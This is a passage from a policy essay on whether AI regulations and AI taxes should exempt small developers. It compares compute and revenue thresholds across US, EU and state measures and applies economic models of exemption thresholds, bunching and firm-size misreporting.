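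The Act's exemptions for research are narrow. One covers models developed solely for scientific research, and Hopkins considers ESM3-large outside it. Another covers research and testing only until the developer places the model on the EU market. The Act does not exempt small developers either. It sets no revenue threshold for its duties, though its preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply.

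Hopkins was writing in November 2025. The AI Office can revise guidelines much faster than legislators can amend the Act, so a drafter should check the current version before copying either paragraph.

### The one attempt to reach biological models by compute

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their security measures and safety tests to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

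Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* collected data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models in early 2024 and found only one above the lower threshold. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap had trained it in China, where a US reporting rule would have been hard to enforce.

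More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the order's compute threshold. The compute used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed the threshold within about a year. ESM3-large would have been well over it. The order might therefore have gradually covered the largest biological models, but RoseTTAFold would have needed about 270 times more compute to reach the threshold.

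The word "primarily" created another gap. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, and they would still make up less than half of its training data. Only the higher threshold would then have applied, and the model would have been below it. Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological data with more than 10^23 operations, probably escaped the biological rule this way.

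The order shows that a drafter can set different compute thresholds for different fields, but not that any such threshold identifies the dangerous models.

### The federal draft and the White House accord

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward in June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the three conditions for a foundation model, but exempts more developers than the state laws do. A company is a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates also took in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. If they took in more than $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer and must hire a licensed outside auditor twice a year.

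The $50 million floor matters most for a startup with plenty of investment and few sales. Suppose a new company raises $1 billion, spends part of it training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and has not yet sold anything. California law would at least require it to publish a report on the model and disclose safety incidents. Under the draft, it would have neither duty until the year after its revenue passed $50 million, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

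The draft's definitions contain no academic exemption, so a university would face stricter rules than in New York. If it had revenue above $500 million and trained such a model, it would need the same audits as OpenAI.

The draft's definition of an affiliate also looks faulty. California's definition covers companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the draft mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out the revenue of a direct parent company, so a large company could easily make a subsidiary look small.

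The draft would also block some state laws for three years, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* calls the bill's biggest controversy. The heading of that part of the draft suggests that the block would cover every state rule on developing AI models. If so, states could not regulate the small, dangerous models that the draft leaves out until the block ended. From 2028, the director of the federal AI standards centre would have to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only Congress could adopt them.

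The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, has no size threshold because it is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A list of names is easy to apply and makes clear who is covered. But it leaves out any small developer that wasn't invited, and a company can decline to join.

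### What the tax proposals exempt

The best-known AI tax proposals are meant to raise money or share the gains from AI, so how they treat small developers has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which members of the US House introduced in August 2026, would fund public jobs. A company would owe the higher of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise with unemployment.

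The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), proposes a tax on "big AI companies" but gives no figure for "big". PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a policy-tracking service, doesn't mention a revenue floor either. It lists an exclusion for some research and non-profit uses but doesn't explain the conditions. For open-weights models, the sponsors would tax the company that deploys the model, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, so a lab that gives its model away would owe nothing on it, however dangerous the model is.

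Senator Sanders's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund would apply only to corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses, according to the bill text from his office. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* adds that selling or developing a model counts as an AI business only above a compute threshold, which the commerce secretary would adjust each year.

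The floor counts only AI receipts, so a drug company with $50 billion in sales and a small AI division would be exempt. The tax is a one-off charge of 50%, payable in shares. Taken by itself, the floor creates an extreme notch, because a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing while one with $201 million could have to hand over half its equity. Companies near the floor would have a very strong incentive to stay below it.

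Academic work on AI taxes has given small developers little attention. Faivre and Cen summarise a paper by Korinek and Lockwood on how governments could raise and redistribute money as AI shifts income from labour to capital. The options include taxes on compute, tokens, profits and consumption, and the summary mentions no relief for small developers. A tax proportional to compute would nearly exempt them anyway. At a rate of 10% of training costs, a lab that spent $10,000 training a model would owe $1,000, which might be less than the cost of filing the return.

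Faivre and Cen give exempting firms below a certain model-size threshold as one example of a tax exemption. They say such exemptions can target a tax more precisely, but warn that they make it harder to define and enforce and could encourage gaming. The example doesn't specify a threshold. Because it is based on the size of the model rather than the firm, a large company with a compact model could benefit while a startup with a large one might not.

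A developer exempt from a tax can still pay part of it. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies may pass the cost on to their customers, including smaller firms. If a startup buys $300,000 of tokens a year and its supplier passes on a 3% tax in full, the startup pays another $9,000 without filing a return.

### The exemptions side by side

The table leaves out bills on DNA synthesis, which regulate a later step than model development.

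| Law or proposal | Size test | Models covered | Universities and research | Can danger override size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Foundation models | No explicit exemption | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Foundation models | Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt | No |
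| EU AI Act and guidelines | Over 10^23 operations; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Mainly models that generate language, images or video | Exempt if solely for scientific research, or before the model reaches the market | Partly, for general-purpose models below 10^25 |
| 2023 US order (rescinded) | Over 10^23 for biology, 10^26 for the rest | Lower line only for primarily biological data | Aimed at companies | Only through the lower line for biology |
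| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 and $50 million revenue; more duties above $500 million | Foundation models | No exemption in the definitions | No |
| White House accord | Named companies | Those companies' work | Not included | No |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | "Big AI companies", no figure from the sponsors | Foundation models | Some research and non-profit uses excluded, according to PRIA | No, rates follow unemployment |
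| Sanders bill | Over $200 million in AI receipts | Models above an adjustable compute line, plus other AI businesses | Applies to corporations and partnerships | No |
| Korinek and Lockwood | None in Faivre and Cen's summary | Depends on the tax | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Faivre and Cen | Model size, as an example without a figure | Depends on the tax | Not part of the example | Not part of the example |

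### A protein lab and a cyber startup

Suppose a university lab trains a protein model with 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly as many as RoseTTAFold, and publishes the weights for free. The model's training compute is 250,000 times below the threshold in California, New York and the federal draft, and 250 times below the EU's threshold and the old US threshold for biology. The tax proposals would take nothing from the lab because it sells nothing. These results would be the same whether the model designed enzymes for washing powder or predicted how a pandemic virus could escape immunity.

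The cyber startup is a harder case. It has ten employees and $2 million in revenue, and sells access to a tool for finding software flaws. It built the tool by fine-tuning an open-weights general model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning took 2 × 10^24 operations, or 1% as many.

In California and New York, a model's compute count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so the startup's tool could count as a frontier model. But whether a person is a frontier developer depends on the compute they have "used, or intends to use". The most natural reading counts only the startup's own 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 2% of the threshold. The startup could also argue that its tool is too narrow to be a foundation model, which has to be designed for general output. The federal draft has no equivalent wording about the compute a person has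 used, but its $50 million floor would exempt the startup anyway.

The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a developer of a general-purpose model only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model did. The startup's 1% is well below that, and the original developer keeps its duties.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the only one of these measures that might apply to the startup. According to PRIA, it would cover those who develop, modify or sell access to qualifying foundation models. If the tool qualified and the special rule for open weights did not shift the tax to someone else, the startup would owe 3% of its revenue, or $60,000 a year. It would owe the same amount if its tool could only repair flaws.

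## Deciding whether an exemption is worth having

An exemption is worth having if the savings in compliance and administration outweigh the extra harm and lost revenue. Economists have studied this trade-off for factories, shops and value-added taxes, where a small firm usually does little harm. Their case for exempting small firms is strong when that holds, but much weaker for a lab whose only model could help someone start an epidemic.

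### The standard case for sparing the smallest

Bradford treats a regulation as justified only where its benefits exceed its costs, and asks whether that can be true for firms of every size. In his model, compliance costs a firm a fixed amount F plus an amount a for each unit of its size. The benefit is an amount b for each unit of size, with nothing fixed, because a firm that employs nobody and makes nothing has no conduct to regulate. The regulator should exempt a firm if F + a × size is greater than b × size, which rearranges to:

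size < F / (b − a)

If the earlier rule, which costs each developer $50,000 a year plus 0.1% of its budget, prevents harm worth 1.1% of the budget, the threshold is $50,000 / (0.011 − 0.001), or $5 million. A startup with a budget of $500,000 would spend $50,500 to prevent $5,500 of harm, so exempting it saves society $45,000 a year.

The evidence on costs is reasonably good, but estimates of the benefits are closer to guesswork. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Firms that report their own costs have a political reason to exaggerate, but most studies using other kinds of data support the same conclusion.

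The legal scholar Richard Pierce objects that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. In Bradford's model, this can lower the exemption threshold but can't eliminate it. The benefit of regulating a firm rises steeply with size at first but still starts at zero, while the cost starts at the fixed cost F, so below some size the rule always costs more than it is worth.

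Exemptions also have costs. Officials must check who qualifies, firms must find out whether they do, and some will restructure in order to qualify. If applying a rule to a small lab costs $60,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm, exempting the lab saves a net $10,000. But if establishing that the lab qualifies costs $15,000, regulating it is cheaper.

Bradford also rejects the common argument that small firms should be exempt because a rule would put them out of business. The relevant cost is that of the firm's cheapest response, which may be to close or merge. In his example, five small firms would each spend 100 on compliance to prevent harm of 90, so an exemption would seem justified if they stayed separate. But they could merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350 and prevent harm of 450, a net gain of 50. Five university labs might achieve something similar without merging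 by sharing one hazard assessor.

### Trading revenue against the cost of collecting it

The tax version of this argument weighs revenue instead of harm. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, derived a simple rule for the case in which firms' sizes are fixed. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, restate it for a general tax:

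threshold = (δN + K) / ((δ − 1) × T)

N is what the government spends to administer the tax for one firm, K is what the firm spends on compliance, and T is the tax rate. The symbol δ is the value to society of a dollar of public money, which is above 1 because other ways of raising that dollar do some economic damage. If δ is 1.2, moving a dollar from a firm to the government makes society 20 cents better off.

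With a 10% tax, $1,000 of administration and $5,000 of compliance, the threshold is $6,200 / 0.02, or $310,000. A firm of that size pays $31,000 in tax. Society gains 20% of this, or $6,200, which equals the cost of collecting it. For a value-added tax, the denominator is also multiplied by value added as a share of the firm's sales.

The best exemption threshold for a value added tax falls as the tax rate rises, because each firm then brings in more revenue for the same paperwork. Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat*, estimate the best threshold at $200,000 in sales for a 10% tax. Brookings' *Entrepreneurship and small business under a value added tax* reports their estimates for other rates as $600,000 at 5% and $90,000 at 20%. Governments don't seem to set thresholds this way, since Brookings finds no apparent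 correlation between rates and thresholds across the rich countries of the OECD.

*Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) models an industry in which firms choose whether to enter and how much to produce, and the government pays a fixed administrative cost for each firm it taxes. If the government taxes every firm, it should charge each one a flat fee equal to that cost. If it can exempt firms below a set output, it may do better to exempt a sizable number, even though some medium-sized firms then shrink to escape the tax, leaving a "missing middle" of sizes at which no firm operates. An exemption can therefore be worth having even if some firms shrink to qualify for it. How many firms do so is a separate, empirical question.

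Neither model is designed for a tax that corrects a harm. The Keen and Mintz rule would exempt any lab that owes very little tax, whatever its AI model can do. A drafter who wants to use the rule for a corrective tax should count the harm the tax prevents as a benefit of covering the lab.

Exempting a small developer from a levy may do no harm if the levy gives it no reason to make its model safer. A levy on training costs, for example, takes the same small sum from a protein lab whether or not the lab screened its data for dangerous viruses, so exempting the lab loses almost nothing. An exemption from a levy on compute or revenue is therefore much easier to justify than one from a safety duty or from a levy that depends on how dangerous the model is.

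### When firms change their output in response

Kaplow drops the assumptions that firms keep the same output when a rule is introduced and that regulation eliminates the harm. In his model, firms differ in productivity, and the regulator can observe each firm's output but not its productivity. Each unit of output causes harm hN if the firm is unregulated and a smaller harm hR if it is regulated. Regulation costs a firm K a year plus k per unit, and it applies only to firms that produce more than the exemption level.

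The table shows how this works for four invented firms that sell at $10 a unit. Regulation costs $50 plus $1 a unit, and firms that make 40 units or fewer are exempt. Making q units costs g × q² / 2 dollars, where g is 0.1 for firm A, 0.1125 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.5 for D. Firm A is the most productive because its g is the lowest.

| Firm | Output with no rule | Best output and profit if regulated | Best output and profit if exempt | Choice |
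|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 units, $355 | 40 units, $320 | Accepts regulation |
| B | 89 | 80 units, $310 | 40 units, $310 | Indifferent |
| C | 50 | 45 units, $152.50 | 40 units, $240 | Shrinks to the threshold |
| D | 20 | 18 units, $31 | 20 units, $100 | Carries on as before |

The most productive firms stay large and comply, moderately productive firms cluster at exactly 40 units, and the least productive stay below the threshold and ignore the rule.

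When Firm B shrinks from 80 units to 40, it saves $130 in compliance costs but loses $130 in profit from sales, so the savings are not a net gain for the firm or for society. The same is true of any firm that is indifferent between shrinking and staying large. If a slightly higher exemption leads such a firm to shrink, the only net effect on society is the change in harm.

Shrinking to escape regulation can reduce or increase the total harm a firm does. With hR at $1, firm B does $80 of harm if it stays regulated. If unregulated output does $1.50 of harm per unit, shrinking to 40 units reduces the total to $60, and fewer firms shrink than is best for society. If unregulated output does $3 of harm per unit, the total rises to $120, and too many firms shrink.

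Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firm is on the margin. If the fixed cost doubled to $100, the marginal firm would be more productive, making about 94 units under regulation. Its shrinking would remove more regulated output, which favours a higher exemption. But the higher cost also affects how many firms are near the margin and how strongly they respond, and Kaplow shows that the overall effect can be to raise or lower the best exemption level.

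It can be best to exempt no firms, however much compliance costs. Consider a fifth firm, less productive than D, that would make 10 units and earn $50 if exempt but would close if regulated. If each unregulated unit does $6 of harm, the firm does $60 of harm to earn $50, and society is better off without it. Raising the cost of compliance doesn't change this, because the firm would close anyway. Kaplow's result is more general than Bradford's point about closure. He finds that a regulation can raise welfare even if it makes no firm's output any safer, because it leads firms to produce less.

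Adding a tax on output changes the answer again, depending on which output it covers:

- If the tax covers only exempt output, the best rate is below the full harm hN as long as some firms remain regulated. A higher rate would push too many firms up into regulated production, which also does harm and which nobody taxes.
- If the tax covers only regulated output, the best rate is below hR as long as there is a positive exemption and some firms remain regulated, because a higher rate would push too many firms down into exempt production.
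- If the state can tax both at different rates, it should charge hN on unregulated output and hR on regulated output, and let each firm decide whether to comply.

In the example with harms of $3 and $1, complying would save a firm $2 in tax on each unit and cost it $1 a unit plus the fixed $50. Firms that make more than about 50 units would choose to comply, smaller ones would pay the higher tax, and no exemption would be needed. This is the most attractive arrangement in theory, but the state has to know both harms to set the two tax rates, and nobody can yet measure the harms from AI models with much confidence.

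### When a small lab can do as much harm as a large company

In all these models, the harm at stake depends on the firm's size. Bradford and Kaplow assume that a firm that produces half as much does roughly half the harm, other things being equal. That is reasonable for factory pollution but not for a lab that publishes one set of weights, because a lab with half the staff or budget could put the same file on the internet.

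Bradford's result depends on the benefit of regulation starting at zero. If a duty would instead prevent $1 million of expected harm at any developer with a dangerous model, whatever its size, and would cost $50,000 plus 0.1% of the developer's budget, it is worth imposing on every such developer with a budget below $950 million. The smallest developers are then the cheapest to cover, so there is no longer an argument for exempting them first. The formula would exempt the largest developers instead, but this doesn't show that they should be exempt, since they release more models to more people and the benefit is unlikely to be exactly the same at every size.

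Regulating a lab that models washing-powder enzymes has almost no benefit, however large the lab is, so it should be exempt. Bradford advises defining an exemption by any feature that identifies the firms where regulation does more harm than good, usually a feature that the benefits of regulation increase with. Size can be a poor guide, as his example of a lift shows. A lift usually benefits more disabled people in a busy building than in a quiet one, but this assumes a random mix of visitors. If the only two people who use the quiet building are disabled, the lift could be worth more there.

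Kaplow's model also changes if the danger from firm B's AI model doesn't depend on the firm's output. If firm B shrinks from 80 units to 40, it escapes the safety duty but remains just as dangerous. Every dangerous developer that shrinks to escape the duty therefore adds to expected harm, so it is no longer possible for too few of them to shrink. An exemption also brings in developers that would have stayed out of the market under regulation, each with the full risk of its model. The main remaining benefit is the extra useful work that exempt developers do.

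### A break-even for one developer

Covering a single developer is worthwhile if the yearly probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the damage it would cause and by the share of the risk that the duty removes, exceeds the yearly cost of the duty.

A duty might, for illustration, cost a developer $200,000 a year and cut the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe by 20%. None of these figures is an estimate for a real lab. The expected yearly benefit is $20 billion multiplied by the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the duty, so covering the developer is worth the cost if that probability is above $200,000 / $20 billion, or 1 in 100,000.

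| What changes | Cost per year | Damage | Cut in risk | Covering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | $200,000 | $100 billion | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cheaper duty | $20,000 | $100 billion | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Dearer duty | $2 million | $100 billion | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Smaller catastrophe | $200,000 | $1 billion | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Larger catastrophe | $200,000 | $1 trillion | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
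| Weak duty | $200,000 | $100 billion | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Strong duty | $200,000 | $100 billion | 80% | 1 in 400,000 |
| All three guesses against covering | $2 million | $1 billion | 2% | 1 in 10 |
| All three guesses in favour | $20,000 | $1 trillion | 80% | 1 in 40,000,000 |

A tenfold error in any one guess changes the answer tenfold, and the last two rows differ by a factor of four million. The calculation is useful for finding out which disagreement matters, but it can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about all the inputs. At $1 billion of damage, where California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, the duty is justified only if a lab has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, and very few labs could plausibly be that dangerous. At $1 trillion, the required probability is so low that it would be hard to rule out for any model that predicts how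 a pandemic virus escapes immunity.

How much a duty would cut the risk deserves more attention than it gets. A duty to filter training data may achieve little if anyone can restore the missing abilities after release, so for a model with open weights, a 2% cut could be more realistic than 20%. A review before release could reduce the risk much more if the reviewer can stop publication. A duty that only produces paperwork doesn't reduce the risk, so it isn't justified however likely the harm is.

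The relevant probability is that of a catastrophe that would not happen without this developer's model. If an attacker could download an equally good model elsewhere, restricting this one prevents almost nothing. But if ten labs have interchangeable models, each could qualify for an exemption under this test even though covering all ten would be well worth the cost, so a drafter should assess close substitutes together.

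A drafter also should not exempt a developer just because its model is probably harmless. If there is a 90% chance that a model adds no risk and a 10% chance that it adds a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, the average added risk is 1 in 50,000 a year, twice the break-even in the first row. Covering the developer is therefore worth the cost, even though the money will most likely be wasted.

### Developers that could not pay for the damage

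An exemption from regulation would matter less if developers still feared being sued. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care, but it can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay a judgment "judgment-proof".

Under the starting guesses above, a startup with $500,000 in assets has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, so its expected loss is $5 a year. A precaution that cut the risk by 20% would be worth $1 a year to the startup and $200,000 a year to society. A company with more than $100 billion in assets would save the full $200,000 if the courts held it liable for all the harm. Most large companies fall in between. One with $1 billion would save only $2,000, so for harm on this scale liability gives almost all developers only a weak incentive to take precautions, and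 gives small ones a negligible incentive.

There is some evidence that firms exploit this limit. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries that were subject to liability. He notes that judgment-proof firms are a standard reason for regulation, yet regulators often exempt the firms for which that reason is strongest.

The problem is less extreme for a university lab, which usually isn't a separate legal entity and may belong to an institution with billions of dollars. But even a university with $10 billion could pay only a tenth of the damage in this example.

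A corrective levy avoids part of the problem because the developer pays before any harm occurs. But a levy equal to the expected harm would be $1 million a year here, twice what the startup owns, so in practice it would be a ban. That is the right result if the model is worth less than $1 million a year to its users combined. If the model is worth more but the startup can't collect enough of that value to pay the levy, the ban is a mistake.

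### Policing many small developers

Covering small developers also costs the government money. *Too Small to Regulate* (Basu and Dixit, 2017) argues that covering small firms costs far more than covering a few large ones. In the paper's model, inspectors visit a random selection of outlets, such as burger bars. An outlet makes more profit by breaking the rules if no inspector comes. If one does come, the government takes the owner's entire profit, but it can't take more because the owner's liability is limited.

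In one example, there are 100 outlets, and cheating doubles an outlet's profit. An owner with one outlet can gain as much from cheating as it can lose, so it will cheat unless the chance of a visit is at least half, which means the government needs 50 inspectors. If one company owns all 100 outlets, cheating at one of them raises its total profit by 1% and puts all of it at risk. One inspector is enough in that case, because the company will police its own outlets.

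The size of this difference depends on a harsh penalty, which takes a company's whole profit for a violation at one branch. Basu and Dixit acknowledge that courts might refuse to impose it, and that a sole proprietor may have to pay more than the firm's profit, but they expect the direction of the result to hold. They also cite a study of rural Bangladesh in which every sample of milk from small producers had been watered down.

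The argument fits cyber startups fairly well, since they have profits to lose. It is a worse fit for a lab that gives its model away, because a fine limited to profit would be zero whether or not an inspector came. That lab would need a different penalty, such as the loss of a grant, and the inspection would have to happen before release. A university with 100 labs somewhat resembles the burger company. If the regulator holds the university responsible, the university has a reason to check its own labs.

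The break-even calculation should also include enforcement costs. Employing fifty inspectors at $100,000 a year each to oversee 100 labs would cost $50,000 per lab per year. Adding this to the $200,000 cost of the duty raises the required probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 80,000. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the other guesses, so enforcement costs are a poor reason to exempt dangerous small labs. For labs with very little chance of causing harm, these costs strengthen an already good case for exemption.

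### Competition and innovation

The standard argument for exempting small developers is that uniform rules favour large companies. A fixed cost that a large company hardly notices can keep a startup out of the market, which leaves customers with fewer suppliers. Some of the studies Bradford collects support this, though the effects vary in size. After a US mine safety law of 1969, for example, small mines' share of output fell from 1.16% to 1.01%. The evidence on whether large firms profit from costly rules is mixed. They seem to have gained from US drug regulation in the 1960s, but not from limits on cotton dust in factories.

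Bradford gives little weight to this effect on competition. Large firms also buy machinery and distribute goods more cheaply, and economists don't usually want the state to compensate small firms for that. In his view, an exemption is efficient only if it increases the net benefit of the regulation. Kaplow leaves competition out of his model.

In Basu and Dixit's model, fewer, larger firms are easier to police but charge higher prices. Including those higher prices changes their answer considerably. In a burger industry with 1,000 outlets, where an inspector costs $100,000 and cheating saves 25 cents a burger, the best compromise is 16 firms with about 62 outlets each, far from both a monopoly and 1,000 independent shops.

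Competition can also be a reason to cover small firms. Kanbur and Keen point out that it may be desirable to tax small firms even where collecting the tax costs more than it raises, because untaxed firms otherwise have an unfair advantage over taxed rivals. Similarly, a startup that sells a flaw-finding tool without paying for safety checks could undercut a slightly larger firm that pays for them. The argument is weak for protein models that labs give away, because they have no price to undercut.

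Innovation is a better reason for caution. In Kaplow's economic model, a product's price measures what it is worth to its buyers. A free AI model has no price, so a lab may withhold it even when society would want the lab to assess and release it.

Suppose the $200,000 duty leads a lab to withhold a model worth $5 million a year to other researchers. The duty then costs $5 million a year, but it removes all of the model's risk instead of 20%. Covering the lab is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the lab complies. If the model is worth only $500,000 a year, the threshold falls to 1 in 200,000, and society gains more if the lab withholds the model than if it complies.

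A lab that can't afford the duty is therefore not always a good candidate for exemption. If the risk is above 1 in 100,000 and the model is valuable, the state could pay the $200,000 itself. Apart from the cost of raising that money, this wouldn't change the break-even risk, and researchers would keep the model.

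## Setting the threshold so developers do not crowd below it

An exemption threshold gives any developer just above it a reason to get below it. Kaplow's model predicts that some firms will cluster exactly at the threshold, and tax records show that people and firms do this. How many do so depends largely on how sharply the burden jumps at the threshold and how easily they can lower the figure it is based on.

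### How economists measure bunching

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the income tax in Pakistan, where each bracket had its own rate and the rate applied to a person's whole income. Moving up a bracket therefore raised the tax on every rupee, usually by between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points. They had the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return from 2006 to 2008, and measured bunching in four steps:

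1. Sort the taxpayers into narrow income bins, each 100 rupees wide, and count the people in each bin.
2. Leave out the bins around the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many people would have been in the omitted bins if there had been no threshold.
3. Compare the curve with the actual count just below the threshold. The surplus is the bunching.
4. Compare the two again just above the threshold. The shortfall is the gap left by people who moved down.

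People also tend to report round numbers, and legal thresholds are often round, so the curve has to allow for the usual spikes at round numbers.

The gap just above a notch shows what share of people fail to respond to it. Anyone in this band of incomes could work less and keep more money by dropping to the threshold, so the band would be empty if everyone understood the tax and could adjust their income. If the curve predicts 50 people in the band and 40 are there, 80% have not responded. A surplus of 20 people below the threshold would then have been about 100 if everyone could respond.

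In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in such bands did not respond. Without the obstacles that kept them from responding, bunching would have been about ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. Experienced filers were less likely to be in the band. An AI company that employs tax lawyers and plans its training runs months ahead would probably respond more than the average Pakistani taxpayer did.

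A spike is good evidence that people respond to a threshold, but a poor basis for predicting how they would respond to a different tax rate. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that researchers can learn nothing about people's sensitivity to tax rates from the amount of bunching unless they make assumptions about how people differ.

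### Where growth does not pay

A drafter can calculate the band before a law takes effect. Suppose a levy takes a share t of a developer's whole profit once the profit passes a threshold. A developer that earns y above the threshold keeps (1 − t) × y, and it does better than a developer exactly at the threshold only if:

y > threshold / (1 − t)

At a rate of 5%, the developer has to earn at least 5.3% more than the threshold before the growth pays. Kleven and Waseem give a more general formula, for a taxpayer who already pays a rate t and whose tax at the threshold rises by a lump sum F and by an extra rate d on everything earned:

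width of band = (F + d × threshold) / (1 − t − d)

The band is much wider if the levy falls on revenue, because most of a developer's revenue goes on costs. A developer with profit margin m keeps m of each dollar of revenue if it stays below the threshold, but only m − t of every dollar if it goes above, where t is the levy rate. Growing past the threshold therefore raises its profit only if revenue exceeds the threshold multiplied by m / (m − t). With a 20% margin and a 5% levy, revenue has to be more than a third above the threshold. With the same levy and a margin of 5% or less, growing past the threshold never raises profit.

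A developer that crosses the threshold and takes on a safety duty with a fixed cost K needs K / m in extra revenue to recover the cost, where m is its profit margin. Within that band of revenue, it earns less profit than it would just below the threshold. If the duty costs $2 million a year and the developer's margin is 20%, the band is $10 million wide.

| Rule above the threshold | Threshold | Growth does not pay between |
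|---|---|---|
| 5% of all profit | $10 million of profit | $10 million and $10.53 million |
| 5% of all revenue, 20% margin | $10 million of revenue | $10 million and $13.33 million |
| $2 million duty, 20% margin | $500 million of revenue | $500 million and $510 million |
| $2 million duty, 20% margin | $10 million of revenue | $10 million and $20 million |

The last two rows have the same duty and the same $10 million band. A company with $500 million in revenue can cross the band by growing 2%, but one with $10 million has to double its revenue. A fixed duty is therefore much more likely to keep developers below a low threshold than a high one.

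These figures are minimums, because a developer whose extra sales earn less than its average sales might choose to shrink even from above the band. However, the formulas assume that developers want profit this year. Many startups lose money to grow, and their investors would be unhappy if they turned away customers to avoid a safety assessment. A lab that gives its models away has no profit margin, so no amount of growth would cover the cost of the duty.

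### French firms with 49 employees

French employers that reach 50 workers must set up a works council (a committee that represents the staff) with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan, and report every employment contract to the government each month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these duties cost, using the tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

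In most countries, the number of firms falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law. In France, this pattern breaks at 50 workers, with too many firms just below 50, too few between 50 and about 58, and fewer than expected at every larger size. From the shape of this break, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages can fall only partly, and at 1.3% if wages are fully flexible.

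Some evidence suggests that firms really did hold back from hiring. About 12% of firms with 49 workers had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 workers and 2% of firms with 52. Just below the threshold, employees also worked about 3.6% more hours a year and firms invested more per worker, as if managers were trying to produce more without hiring.

Firms could also have split into smaller companies. Garicano and colleagues found the same break among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting can't explain all of it. But the break was weaker when they counted each group as a single firm, which suggests that some groups had divided themselves up.

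They thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, since workers are hard to hide and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, reached a very different conclusion by checking the tax returns against payroll records. Employers must file these records for every worker and face heavy fines for errors. When the researchers recalculated each firm's headcount from the payroll records, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

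The share of firms that reported too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one worker jumped among firms that actually had 50, by two among those that had 51, and so on. Honest mistakes would not follow this pattern, since each error brings the reported figure to exactly 49.

The headcount on the tax form doesn't affect a firm's tax, and a false one carries no tax penalty. But it is often the only figure the public can see, so a union looking for firms without a works council has to rely on it. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported headcount passed 49. It hardly changed when the real full-time equivalent passed 49, although that is the figure the law uses. The firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as the others.

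The two teams still disagree about the larger firms. Garicano and colleagues report that their cost estimate holds up in payroll data, because it depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 employees and less on the spike. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper behind the brief by Askenazy and colleagues, reports that this shortage also disappears in the payroll data. I find the works council evidence hard to explain unless much of the spike is misreporting, so a drafter should not rely on the 3.4% figure.

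If a lab developing dangerous models does less work to stay exempt, society loses some research, but if it only underreports its work, the research continues, along with a risk the regulator doesn't know about.

### British firms below the VAT threshold

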